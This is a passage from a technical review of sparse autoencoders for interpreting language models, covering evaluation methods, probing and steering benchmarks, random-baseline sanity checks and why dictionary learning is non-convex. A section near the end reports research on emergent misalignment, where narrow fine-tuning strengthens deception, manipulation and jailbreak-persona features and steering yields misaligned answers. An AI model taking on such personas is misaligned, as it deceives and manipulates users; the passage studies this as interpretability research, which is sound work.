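One study can count in several cells, so the totals overlap. The tracing column adds up to 12, so at most 12 of the 138 studies are coded as working out how one feature depends on another. At least 55 are coded as editing a model or building a system. Most of the work therefore describes or uses features, and little of it reconstructs the computation that connects them.

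The eight studies that introduce a new sparsity rule have no codes for any contribution other than description. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against reading too much into such gaps, because a missing code means only that they did not extract that kind of contribution from the paper. The counts also don't measure the quality of the studies.

### Four outcomes that can come apart

"Success" with an SAE can mean any of four things, which Lamsiyah and colleagues define separately:

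- Recoverability is whether the method finds the true features, in cases where someone has specified what they are.
- Semantic interpretability is whether a description of a latent correctly predicts when it fires or what effect it has, and does so better than alternative descriptions.
- Mechanistic faithfulness is whether an explanation identifies computations that the original model uses.
- Behavioral utility is success on a stated task, including any cost to competing goals.

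One outcome does not guarantee another. For example, a latent can be useful for controlling a model even if the explanation of how it works is wrong. Low reconstruction error means only that the codes reproduce the activations, so it does not establish any of the four outcomes.

Researchers can measure recoverability directly only on synthetic data, where they chose the true features. Real language models have no agreed list of features to compare with a dictionary, and the other three outcomes give only partial evidence about whether the dictionary is right, so a poor training result is hard to detect. A dictionary might miss many true features and still contain enough readable and useful latents to look successful.

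### Testing the claim that a latent represents sentiment

Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a claim, not the paper that makes it. Their scheme, slightly condensed, is as follows.

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description fits the latent | A label supported only by selected examples that activate it | The label predicts activation on unseen positive and negative examples | The label survives difficult negatives and counterexamples, and distinguishes the latent from similar ones |
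| The latent predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Good performance on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | Tests of generalization and calibration, equal supervision for the baseline, checks for confounding and leaked data |
| The latent has a role in the model's mechanism | Latents that fire together, or changes in behavior without adequate controls | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | Controlled changes of meaning, controls for reconstruction error, tests of other pathways |
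| The latent can control a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with other capabilities checked | Matched baselines and feature selection, tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

A researcher who says a latent "represents" positive sentiment could mean that the latent predicts sentiment, that it can steer sentiment, or that the model itself uses it to classify sentiment, and each meaning requires different tests.

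The researcher might start with the passages that activate the latent most strongly and find that they are all enthusiastic film reviews. This is weak evidence for the label, since the latent might respond to film reviews in general or to words such as "wonderful". A better test is to use the label to predict which unseen passages will activate the latent. These passages should include difficult cases, such as "not bad at all", which is positive without an obviously positive word, and "I wanted to love this", which is negative despite the word "love". The researcher should also check that the label does not fit an unrelated latent just as well.

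A supervised probe trained on the original activations with the same labels is the natural comparison for the claim that the latent predicts sentiment. If the probe does equally well, the latent still predicts sentiment, but the SAE has not improved the prediction.

To test control, the researcher can raise the latent's value and see whether the model's output becomes more positive. As with a transcoder, the edit should add only the decoded change in the code, D(z′ − z), to the original activation. Replacing the whole activation with the decoded version of z′ would mix the effect of the edit with the effect of reconstruction error. Adding only the change can still push the activation into a state that the model would never reach on real text, so it is useful to compare the result with random edits of the same size.

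The effect of amplifying features can depend heavily on the prompt. Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalyze a 2026 experiment in which Li and colleagues amplified a set of sentiment features in Gemma 2 2B and measured how well the model classified sentences by sentiment. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 45.3 to 82.5 with one prompt but only from 86.4 to 89.4 with another. The second prompt left less room for improvement, but the experiment did not establish that this caused the smaller gain.

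### A successful edit can mislead

It is harder to show that the model itself uses the latent. In 2024, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that an edit can change a model's answer through a pathway the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues illustrate this with three-dimensional activations, and their example fits the sentiment case well.

Suppose a positive review has the activation x_A = (2, 0, 1) and a negative review has x_B = (0, 0, 0). The later layers output the sum of the second and third coordinates, which is 1 for the positive review and 0 for the negative one. The first coordinate differs between the reviews but doesn't affect the output. The second can affect the output but is zero for both reviews. The difference in output therefore comes entirely from the third coordinate.

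Suppose the researcher has found the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 and believes it represents sentiment. Its dot product with x_A is √2, so the part of x_A along v is √2·v = (1, 1, 0). Copying this part into the negative review changes the output from 0 to 1, as the researcher would hope, but copying one coordinate at a time shows what went wrong.

| Copied from the positive review to the negative one | New activation | Output |
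|---|---|---|
| Part along v | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| First coordinate only | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Second coordinate only | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Third coordinate only | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

The edit along v takes information from a coordinate that the later layers don't use and writes it into one that is normally inactive. A latent that detects and writes along v would activate on the positive review but not on the negative one, and editing it would change the output. It would therefore meet the moderate standard for a mechanistic role even though it has no such role.

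This example proves that the failure is possible, not that it is common in trained SAEs. The opposite mistake can also happen, because switching off a latent that the model uses may have no effect if the model has a redundant route to the same answer.

### Causes of failed recovery, and what the surveys say about optimization

Lamsiyah and colleagues identify four possible reasons why a researcher looking for a feature may find no matching latent. They recommend varying the suspected cause while holding the other three fixed.

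The SAE may be designed for the wrong structure, such as single directions when a feature occupies a plane. Its sparsity rule may allow too few or too many active latents, or may be based on wrong assumptions about how often features occur. In one synthetic test, a method recovered every feature when its assumptions covered the true frequency and almost none when they did not. The training data may contain too few examples of the feature. The encoder may also produce a worse code than the dictionary allows.

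Lamsiyah and colleagues call this last problem the "optimization gap", the difference between the encoder's one-pass code and the best code a search could find. Sun, Wang and Hu studied it on Gemma 2 2B in 2026, using a 200-step search as a reference. Closing the gap improves z for a given D, but it does not show that the columns of D are the right ones.

Lamsiyah and colleagues do not discuss local minima or the non-convexity of training, so they leave out the harder half of dictionary learning. Their list therefore omits a fifth cause, which is that training can settle on a poor dictionary even when the assumptions, sparsity rule, data and encoder are all adequate. Shu and colleagues include training in their technical framework as a set of effective strategies.

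Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss identifiability. Reordering or rescaling the latents makes no substantive difference, but if the true features are correlated or hierarchical, the same activations may support substantively different dictionaries. This problem is distinct from spurious minima because several dictionaries might all have the lowest possible loss, in which case a better optimizer would not help to choose between them.

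Comparing SAEs from different training runs can reveal unstable results, but Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that even a latent that reappears in every run may not represent what its label describes. They propose a further experiment that would match latents across random seeds, paraphrases and languages, then test whether matching latents have the same effect when edited. Unmatched latents and latents with similar firing rates would serve as controls.

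### Why studies disagree about usefulness

Many of the disagreements that Lamsiyah and colleagues examine come from unequal comparisons. In text classification, some researchers reported that SAE features beat the model's ordinary activations, while others found that the advantage shrank once the baseline could combine information from all the tokens. The studies also differ in their data, classifiers and feature selection, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole disagreement.

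Methods can also differ in how much information they use about the correct answer. One method for question answering with retrieved documents adjusts SAE latents to correct errors caused by distracting documents. It optimizes the adjustment toward the known correct answer, on questions selected because the model is vulnerable to distraction. Its success shows that adjusting latents can correct such errors. A system in ordinary use would first have to detect the error and find the answer itself, so comparing its success rate with this method's would be misleading.

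The choice of test questions creates a similar problem in unlearning, where the aim is to remove particular knowledge from a model. One study of Gemma 2B used only the 172 of 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions that the model answered correctly under all 24 orderings of the options. This is a sensible way to find knowledge that the model reliably has, but the results can't be compared with those on the full set of questions.

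Lamsiyah and colleagues ran no new experiments on models, and they present their numerical comparisons as illustrations, not as a meta-analysis. They also note some conflicts without resolving them. For example, one paper's reported results on a steering benchmark use an SAE strength of 5, but its text gives 15 as the best strength.

The surveys recommend starting with simpler tools when the target is already known: a well-tuned supervised probe for prediction, directions computed straight from the activations for controlling output, and possibly neurons, attention heads or a transcoder for testing a hypothesis about a specific computation. They find SAEs more compelling when researchers do not yet know what they are looking for, want one set of features for many questions, or can show that SAEs are more precise or need fewer resources.

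Lamsiyah and colleagues make a narrower case for SAEs than Shu and colleagues did a year earlier. Both groups call the method promising and distinguish explanations based on a latent's inputs from those based on its effects. But Shu and colleagues present SAEs' ability to separate features as the reason for using them, while Lamsiyah and colleagues treat it as something each study has to establish. Timing may explain part of the difference, since almost half of the studies in the later survey are dated 2026.

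## Tests of whether the learned features are meaningful and useful

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers test SAEs indirectly. They check whether a short description predicts when a latent fires, whether latents help classify text, and whether editing latents changes the model's output as intended. The results are mixed and depend heavily on what each experiment compared the SAE with.

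### Automated explanation scores

A dictionary with tens of thousands of latents is too large to label by hand, so researchers usually have one language model write the labels and another grade them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a typical procedure. For each latent, GPT-4o-mini wrote a short description based on up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. A second copy of the model then used the description to predict whether each of 100 passages activated the latent. Half of them did. The score, which is the share of correct predictions, averaged 0.90 for a trained BatchTopK SAE, compared with 0.50 for random guessing.

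A high score means that the description predicts the latent's activity. The language model might still not use the latent, and the property described might be trivial. For example, a latent that fired only on the word "the" would score very well.

SAEs outperform individual neurons, their original point of comparison, but results are less favorable in harder comparisons. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measured how much a unit's distribution of activations differs from one concept to another. On Gemma 2 2B and DeepSeek-R1, SAE latents separated concepts better than the models' neurons did. Partly suppressing latents also gave more precise control over a concept than partly suppressing neurons.

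### SAEs trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on models that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained TopK SAEs on the activations and scored explanations of 100 latents from each SAE. In this version of the test, a language model sees passages with certain tokens marked and judges whether the marks show where the latent fires.

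For Pythia-6.9B, the scores of the trained and randomized models overlapped. Among the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower, which agrees with an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Heap and colleagues also ran a control that helps explain the overlap. When they gave each token a fresh random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to about chance. An ordinary random transformer gives every occurrence of a token the same starting vector. Enough of that information survives the random layers for a latent to fire on one particular word, which makes the latent easy to describe.

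Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. The spread increased in later layers of trained models, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties, but stayed low in randomized models. The measure is only a rough guide to abstractness, but the results suggest that SAEs on trained models find something beyond word identity that average explanation scores don't capture.

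### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomized part of the SAE. In one version, they fixed the decoder columns at random directions and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder rows, so training could change each latent's threshold and decoder column but not the direction it detects. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder columns could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

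The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160 at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Probing accuracy measures how well text can be classified using only the one or five latents that differ most between the classes. The editing test replaces one subject's latent values with another's, for example replacing the values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit changes the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

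| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Fixed decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Fixed encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen SAE also had an average explanation score of 0.88, close to the fully trained SAE's 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, so the usual metrics can't be used to establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

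Saying that the baselines "match" the fully trained SAE is too strong. Across two layers of Gemma 2 2B and one layer of Llama 3 8B, with three training runs each, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for single-latent probing, and 20 of 30 for editing. No single baseline did well on every measure.

The soft-frozen decoder also has plenty of room to learn, so its directions are not simply random. A column that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Tightening the constraint to 0.95 lowers the possible cosine from 0.6 to about 0.31. With the tighter constraint, explained variance fell to 0.69, while the editing score fell only to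 0.68.

The fixed decoder is limited as a probing baseline for a different reason: probing uses only the latent values, which come from the encoder, and the encoder was trained.

The fixed-encoder result is the hardest to dismiss. The encoder's latents detect random directions, yet the best single latent classified text with 64% accuracy. With over 73,000 latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the evaluations rather than of SAEs. Their synthetic tests support this criticism, since good reconstruction often came with poor recovery of the true features. A good benchmark score for a new SAE therefore means little until someone has also scored a partly random version of it.

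### Sparse probing against ordinary probes

If each latent represents one concept, a classifier built on a few latents should need little data and resist noise. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 binary classification datasets, with tasks such as recognizing ungrammatical sentences or the names of basketball players. They ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and took the activation at the last token. For the SAE probe, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared this probe with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network.

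An SAE probe will win on some datasets by luck, so Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method that did best on validation data, with and without SAE probes among the options, and compared the test results. With plentiful, balanced data, including SAE probes led to one being chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets and made test results slightly worse on average. SAEs also gave no advantage when the training set was cut to as few as two examples or when one class was rare. In a direct comparison with logistic regression, they had no advantage even when up to half the labels were corrupted.

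SAE probes also often generalized worse to test data that differed from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.) When the researchers translated the prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. The latent's description, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation.

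An earlier study at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes. It used each latent's maximum over all tokens in a passage, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they switched to the maximum, the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the raw-activation probes still used only the last token. Adding a baseline that learned which tokens to attend to lowered the SAE win rate to 8.7%.

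One reason to expect such results is that the code is computed from the activation, so it can't contain information that the activation lacks. With imperfect reconstruction, it contains less. An SAE probe can therefore outperform a probe on the activations only if its latents make the relevant information easier to learn from. Kantamneni and colleagues add that even a dictionary of the true features might help only a little, in which case probing would be a poor test of whether an SAE has found them.

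Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its own negative results on downstream tasks in March 2025 and announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority. The announcement carried particular weight because Rajamanoharan, Conmy and Nanda, who had helped develop gated and JumpReLU SAEs, co-wrote it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe the decision as a response to large evaluations such as the probing study. They argue that this does not mean SAEs are useless, for reasons explained in the section on discovery below.

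### Why an edit should keep the reconstruction error

Experiments on control change the code from z to z′ and observe the model's output. As in the sentiment example, putting the decoded version of z′ in place of the whole activation would also discard the reconstruction error, e. The original activation is

x = Dz + b + e.

Keeping e while changing the code gives

x′ = Dz′ + b + e = x + D(z′ − z).

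In the earlier worked example, x = (1.2, 1.6) had the code (0.2, 0.6, 1.0, 0) and the reconstruction (0.8, 1.4). Suppose a researcher switches off latent 2, whose column is (0, 1).

| Method | New activation | Change from x |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the edited code | (0.8, 0.8) | (−0.4, −0.8) |
| Keep the reconstruction error | (1.2, 1.0) | (0, −0.6) |

Latent 2 writes only to the second coordinate, but plain decoding changes the first as well. If the model's answer changed, the researcher could not tell whether the latent or the omitted reconstruction error was responsible. A useful check is to leave the latents unedited (z′ = z). The second method then returns x exactly, while plain decoding returns (0.8, 1.4).

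If the SAE has captured only part of a feature, the rest remains in the error e. When e is kept, switching off the latent will therefore not fully remove the feature from the activation.

### Steering toward a chosen concept

Steering means changing a model's activations during generation to influence its output. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with other ways of making Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their answers. The concepts came from existing descriptions of SAE latents, with 500 for each of four layers, two in the 2B model and two in the 9B model. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for use of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

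The benchmark also tests how well each method detects text that contains the concept. Difference-in-means, the simplest of the competing methods, averages the activations on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction for both detection and steering.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
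|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labeled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions explain part of the SAEs' weak performance. Automatically written descriptions tend to focus on particular tokens and miss broader concepts. Choosing the latent by labeled examples instead of by description raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so the descriptions caused most of the detection problem, but it did not improve steering. The linear probe was excellent at detection but steered worse than the SAE, so a direction that detects a concept well may not work well for making the model produce it.

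Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, reply that the benchmark was unfair to SAEs. They labeled latents using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball". They filtered out rare tags and latents with little effect on the output, then kept the 50 best-matching pairs of latent and tag for each forum and set a separate steering strength for each pair. On Gemma 2 9B, latents from several forums steered about as well as the LoRA result in *AxBench*, though not as well as prompting.

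This is good evidence that some latents steer much better than the benchmark suggested. The comparison with LoRA is less secure because the concepts were different, and prompting also scored higher on the new concepts, perhaps because the tags were simpler. Jørgensen and Hansen also selected the best-matching pairs, whereas Wu and colleagues fixed the concepts first and then looked for latents. Someone who needs to steer toward one particular concept also has to start with the concept, and may find no suitable latent. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as controlled damage to the model and see its value mainly in research, as a causal check on what a latent represents.

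### Steering the output language

The largest gap appears in *CLaS-Bench* (2026), which tests whether steering can make a model answer in a chosen language. It has 70 questions in each of 32 languages. The score, from 0 to 100, is the harmonic mean of how often answers are in the target language and how relevant they are to the question. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a difference-in-means direction in the residual stream scored 84.5, and the SAE version of the same method scored 42.3. Asking for the language in the prompt scored about 67, and adjusting language-specific neurons scored 80.1. SAE scores ranged from 6.1 for Tibetan to 85.4 for Chinese.

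The SAE edit kept the reconstruction error, so the damage described above does not explain the gap. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the comparison is between two complete procedures, which differ in more than the use of an SAE. The best residual-stream setting used layer 20, while the best SAE setting used layer 25, and SAEs were available at only five layers. The residual-stream procedure worked better, but the comparison does not isolate the SAE's dictionary as the cause.

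The algebra of the two methods narrows down where else the difference could come from. Averaging x = Dz + b + e over each language and subtracting gives

x̄_target − x̄_source = D(z̄_target − z̄_source) + (ē_target − ē_source).

The residual-stream method steers along the left side. The SAE method steers along the first term on the right, so it omits any difference between languages that the SAE fails to reconstruct. Keeping e during the edit does not restore this difference, because e still comes from the original text. If the two methods used the same layer, their steering directions would differ only by this omission.

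Their steps could still differ in length even though both methods used a strength of 5, because the SAE method sets the length of the change in the code, and the decoder can then stretch or shrink that change. A fair test of the dictionary would use the same layer for both methods and make the final changes to x equal in length. Even then, it would test a combination of many latents, so it would provide little evidence about whether individual latents are meaningful.

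### Discovering unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that most of these disappointing results come from probing and steering, where the researcher names a concept in advance and there are many good ways to detect or produce it. An SAE is more likely to be useful when the researcher wants to discover the concept, because it supplies a long but manageable list of candidates from which to pick those that meet some criterion.

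Their first example comes from Movva and colleagues, who studied which properties of a news headline predict how many readers click on it. They trained an SAE on text embeddings of headlines, selected the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe them. Each description served as a hypothesis, for example that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models or asking a language model directly, and human raters found them more helpful.

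In the other main example, Lindsey and colleagues studied how a language model completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". A unit for "rabbit", the last word of the second line, was already active when the first line ended. Editing experiments confirmed that the model was planning its rhyme. A researcher who didn't already suspect this would have had trouble training a probe for it.

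Errors in the dictionary also matter less for discovery than for detection. Once a latent has led researchers to a hypothesis about headlines, they can label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. That test can still give the right answer if the latent misses half of the relevant headlines, whereas a detector that relied on the latent would miss them too.

The probing study offers some unplanned evidence on this question. In a dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for ungrammatical text often conflicted with the labels and was usually correct when it did. A majority vote of three language models later differed from 25% of the labels. In another dataset, meant for distinguishing human from AI writing, a punctuation latent led them to notice that the AI texts ended in a period more often than the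 human texts.

Kantamneni and colleagues count these cases against SAEs because logistic regression could reveal the same problems. But they found both problems through SAE latents and tried logistic regression afterward. That order supports Peng and colleagues' view, although two anecdotes can't show how often SAEs lead to discoveries that other methods miss.

The argument has weak points. Movva co-wrote both the headline study and the paper that cites it as evidence. The headline study also trained its SAE on headline embeddings and used it to study headlines, so its success does not show that the latents match a model's own features. The couplet study used a close relative of the SAE, not a standard one. Peng and colleagues also accept that SAEs may still prove useful for known concepts, so the division between known and unknown concepts is more a summary of results so far than a limit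 on what SAEs can do.

### Persona features and emergent misalignment

SAE latents helped OpenAI researchers explain emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly on unrelated topics. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* used an SAE to compare a model's activations before and after such training, and found several latents associated with misaligned characters. The paper labeled the most influential one a "toxic persona" latent. Increasing this latent's activity made the model more misaligned, and suppressing it made it less misaligned.

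This suggests that the effects of narrow training spread because the bad examples strengthen a general character that the model can already represent, and that character affects its answers on every subject. The toxic-persona latent also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and sometimes showed a problem before tests of the models' answers did. Fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data reversed the misalignment.

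Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Training on misaligned data strengthened latents related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened latents related to safety and the assistant's identity. Steering with a single latent made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and brought the rate of such answers in misaligned models almost back to normal. To find out where the latents came from, the researchers searched a million web documents from a pre-training corpus for text linked to them, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful power.

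As the earlier sentiment example suggested, steering might work through a pathway the model does not normally use. That is less likely here because the latents also change during fine-tuning, without any edit. Other changes that the SAE's dictionary fails to capture may still contribute to the misalignment.

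## Why the training problem is not convex

Tests of a finished SAE cannot show whether training reached the lowest possible loss or stopped short of it. Training can stop short because the loss is non-convex, for four reasons: training multiplies two unknowns, the sparsity rule can switch latents on and off abruptly, a single encoder has to produce every code, and the dictionary has a limited number of latents.

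### Multiplying two unknowns

Suppose an SAE with two latents and no biases reconstructs two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the columns of X are the activations and the columns of Z are their codes, the reconstruction is DZ, where D is the decoder matrix. Setting both D and Z to the identity matrix reconstructs X perfectly. The reconstruction stays perfect if the two latents are swapped, because the swap reorders the columns of D and the rows of Z in the same way.

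| Solution | Rows of D, and also of Z | Rows of DZ | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0 |
| Latents swapped | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0 |
| Midpoint of the two | (½, ½), (½, ½) | (½, ½), (½, ½) | 1 |

If the loss were convex, the midpoint of two zero-loss solutions would also have zero loss. But both of the midpoint's columns point along (1, 1), so the reconstruction misses at least half of each activation's squared length, whatever the codes. Adding the ℓ1 penalty doesn't change this gap in loss, because the latent values sum to 2 at both solutions and at the midpoint.

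This problem arises in factorization generally. Haeffele and Vidal (2015) point out in *Global Optimality in Tensor Factorization, Deep Learning, and Beyond* that even if the error is convex in the reconstruction and the penalty is convex in both factors, multiplying the factors typically makes the whole problem non-convex.

A dictionary with m different latents can be ordered in m! ways, all with the same loss. For 16,384 latents, m! has almost 62,000 digits. These orderings do not by themselves make training harder, because they all contain the same columns and training only has to find one of them. They prove that the loss is non-convex, but not that it has spurious minima.

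### Choosing which latents are on

With D fixed, finding the best code is a convex problem under an ℓ1 penalty, but not under a limit on the number of active latents. If the limit is one, the codes (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both allowed, but their midpoint has two active latents and is not allowed, so the set of allowed codes is not convex. An exhaustive search would have to compare every possible set of active latents, and there are more than 10¹⁸⁰ ways to choose 64 latents out of 16,384.

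TopK and JumpReLU SAEs avoid this search because the encoder selects the active latents, but their loss can then jump. In the earlier worked example, the activation (1.2, 1.6) gave pre-activations of 1.2, 1.6, 2.0 and −1.2, and TopK with k = 1 kept latent 3 and reconstructed the activation exactly. If training gradually raises the second pre-activation, the reconstruction stays the same until that pre-activation passes 2.0. Latent 2 then replaces latent 3, the reconstruction becomes (0, 2.0), and the squared error jumps from 0 to 1.6. With JumpReLU, raising latent 3's threshold past 2.0 turns off the only active latent, and the loss jumps from λ to 4.

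The loss can jump between neighboring weight settings, which a convex function cannot do. Averaging over many activations smooths out the jumps and gives JumpReLU training a usable gradient, but a smooth loss can still have many local minima.

### One encoder for every activation

An SAE produces every code with the same matrix E and biases c, so improving one activation's code may worsen another's. The ReLU also makes the loss non-convex in E, even when D is fixed and the penalty is ℓ1.

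One activation, x = 1, and one latent with decoder weight 1 are enough to show that the training problem is not convex. Without biases or a penalty, the loss is (1 − ReLU(e))², where e is the encoder weight. The loss is 1 at e = −1, 1 at e = 0, and 0 at e = 1, so its value at e = 0 lies above the straight line between the other two points. When e is negative, the latent is dead, and small changes to e leave the loss at 1. Every negative e is therefore a spurious minimum, since e = 1 would bring the loss to 0.

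Spurious minima also occur in ReLU networks whose units are not dead. Zhou and Liang (2017), in *Critical Points of Neural Networks*, give an example in a network with one hidden layer. Arjevani and Field (2020), in *Symmetry & critical points for a model shallow neural network*, study families of spurious minima and find that, as the number of hidden units grows, the loss falls toward zero at some types and approaches a positive constant at others. Neither paper is about SAEs, so these results don't show how often spurious minima occur in SAE training.

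The shared encoder also limits which codes an SAE can reach. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives the equation that the best ℓ1 code must satisfy. For unit-length columns and no biases, it is

zᵢ = ReLU(Dᵢ·x − λ/2 − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (Dᵢ·Dⱼ)zⱼ).

The last term reduces a latent's value when other latents with overlapping columns are active. A one-pass encoder has no such term, since it computes each latent without using the values of the others. In the worked example with λ = 0.1, the first two terms alone would give the code (1.15, 1.55, 1.95, 0). With the last term, latent 3 stays at 1.95 and accounts for almost all of the activation, which leaves latents 1 and 2 just below zero. The best code is therefore (0, 0, 1.95, 0).

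If all the columns are perpendicular, the last term is zero and an ordinary encoder can produce the best codes. But a d-dimensional space can hold only d such columns. Dorrell notes that separate encoder and decoder weights can also work when no two columns have a positive dot product, which allows at most 2d columns; most SAEs have many more.

### Rewriting the problem in terms of similarities

The remaining reason, limited width, is easiest to see after a change of variables. Building on *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations* (Bach, Mairal and Ponce, 2008), Dorrell rewrites dictionary learning with an ℓ1 penalty so that the latents' order no longer matters. The derivation has three steps.

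1. Let sᵢ be the sum of latent i's values over all N activations. The penalty λ‖Dᵢ‖sᵢ does not change if the column gets longer and the values shrink to match. Replace it with (λ/2)(‖Dᵢ‖² + sᵢ²), which is never smaller and is equal when ‖Dᵢ‖ = sᵢ. The best solutions are the same apart from scale.
2. For any given codes, finding the best D and b is now a least-squares problem with a known formula. Substituting that formula leaves a problem in the codes alone.
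3. The result depends on the codes only through Q = ZᵀZ, an N × N matrix whose entries are the dot products between the codes of each pair of activations.

Up to a constant factor, the loss becomes

F(Q) = tr[(½λI + Q̄)⁻¹X̄ᵀX̄] + the sum of all entries of Q,

where tr adds up the diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix, and the bars mean that the average over activations has been subtracted from the codes and the data. The first term covers the reconstruction error and the column lengths, and the second is the sparsity penalty. Both are convex in Q.

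In the swapped-latents example, both perfect solutions have Q equal to the identity matrix, so the two points used to prove non-convexity correspond to a single Q. All m! orderings of a larger dictionary also share one Q.

Q must also come from codes with no negative values. Such matrices, called completely positive, form a convex set. The only remaining non-convex constraint is that the codes can use at most m latents. Suppose there are two activations and m = 1. The latent can fire on the first activation alone, giving Q diagonal entries of 1 and 0, or on the second alone, giving 0 and 1. The midpoint of these two matrices has ½ and ½ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and would need two latents.

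In general, putting two solutions' dictionaries side by side and scaling down the codes gives their midpoint, but this may take 2m latents. Any completely positive N × N matrix can be built with at most N(N+1)/2 latents, so with that many latents the limit on width no longer matters. The problem is then convex in Q, so every local minimum in Q is global. Dorrell shows that this still holds with a ReLU encoder, because doubling an encoder row and its bias doubles the latent's values.

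### Why this does not make training practical

For N activations, the required width is N(N+1)/2 latents. Bricken and colleagues trained on 8 billion activations, which would require about 3 × 10¹⁹ latents. Even a single batch of 4,096 activations would require 8.4 million latents.

A convex problem can also be hard to solve. Deciding whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard, so an algorithm working with Q could not easily check that it had stayed within the allowed set. Bach and colleagues warn that their own convex version may take exponential time to compute.

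Training also adjusts E and D, not Q, and a problem that is convex in Q need not be convex in the weights. Bach and colleagues warn that a search over the two factors may have several local minima even when the dictionary is very wide. For a broad class of factorizations, including networks with one layer of ReLU units, Haeffele and Vidal prove that a path on which the loss never rises leads from any starting point to a global minimum if there are more latents than entries in the data matrix. Both statements can be true because such a path can cross flat stretches, where gradient descent has no slope to follow.

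### One direction per data point

Even if training at this width were possible, the lowest loss would come from giving every activation its own column, the useless outcome that Gao and colleagues warned about. If an activation uses two latents with different unit-length columns, the length of the reconstruction z₁D₁ + z₂D₂ is less than z₁ + z₂. A single new unit-length column in the direction of that reconstruction would therefore reproduce it with a smaller penalty.

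Activations can share a column if they lie on the same ray from the bias b. Activations within λ/2 of b need no latent, because shrinkage would reduce its value to zero. When Dorrell trained a dictionary with 30 latents on points arranged in a two-dimensional cross, only four became active, one for each arm, and feature splitting stopped there. But when two features occur together in varying proportions, each proportion lies on a different ray, and the best wide dictionary contains columns for the combinations instead of the two features. The limit on width, which makes the problem non-convex, therefore also forces the dictionary to reuse its columns.

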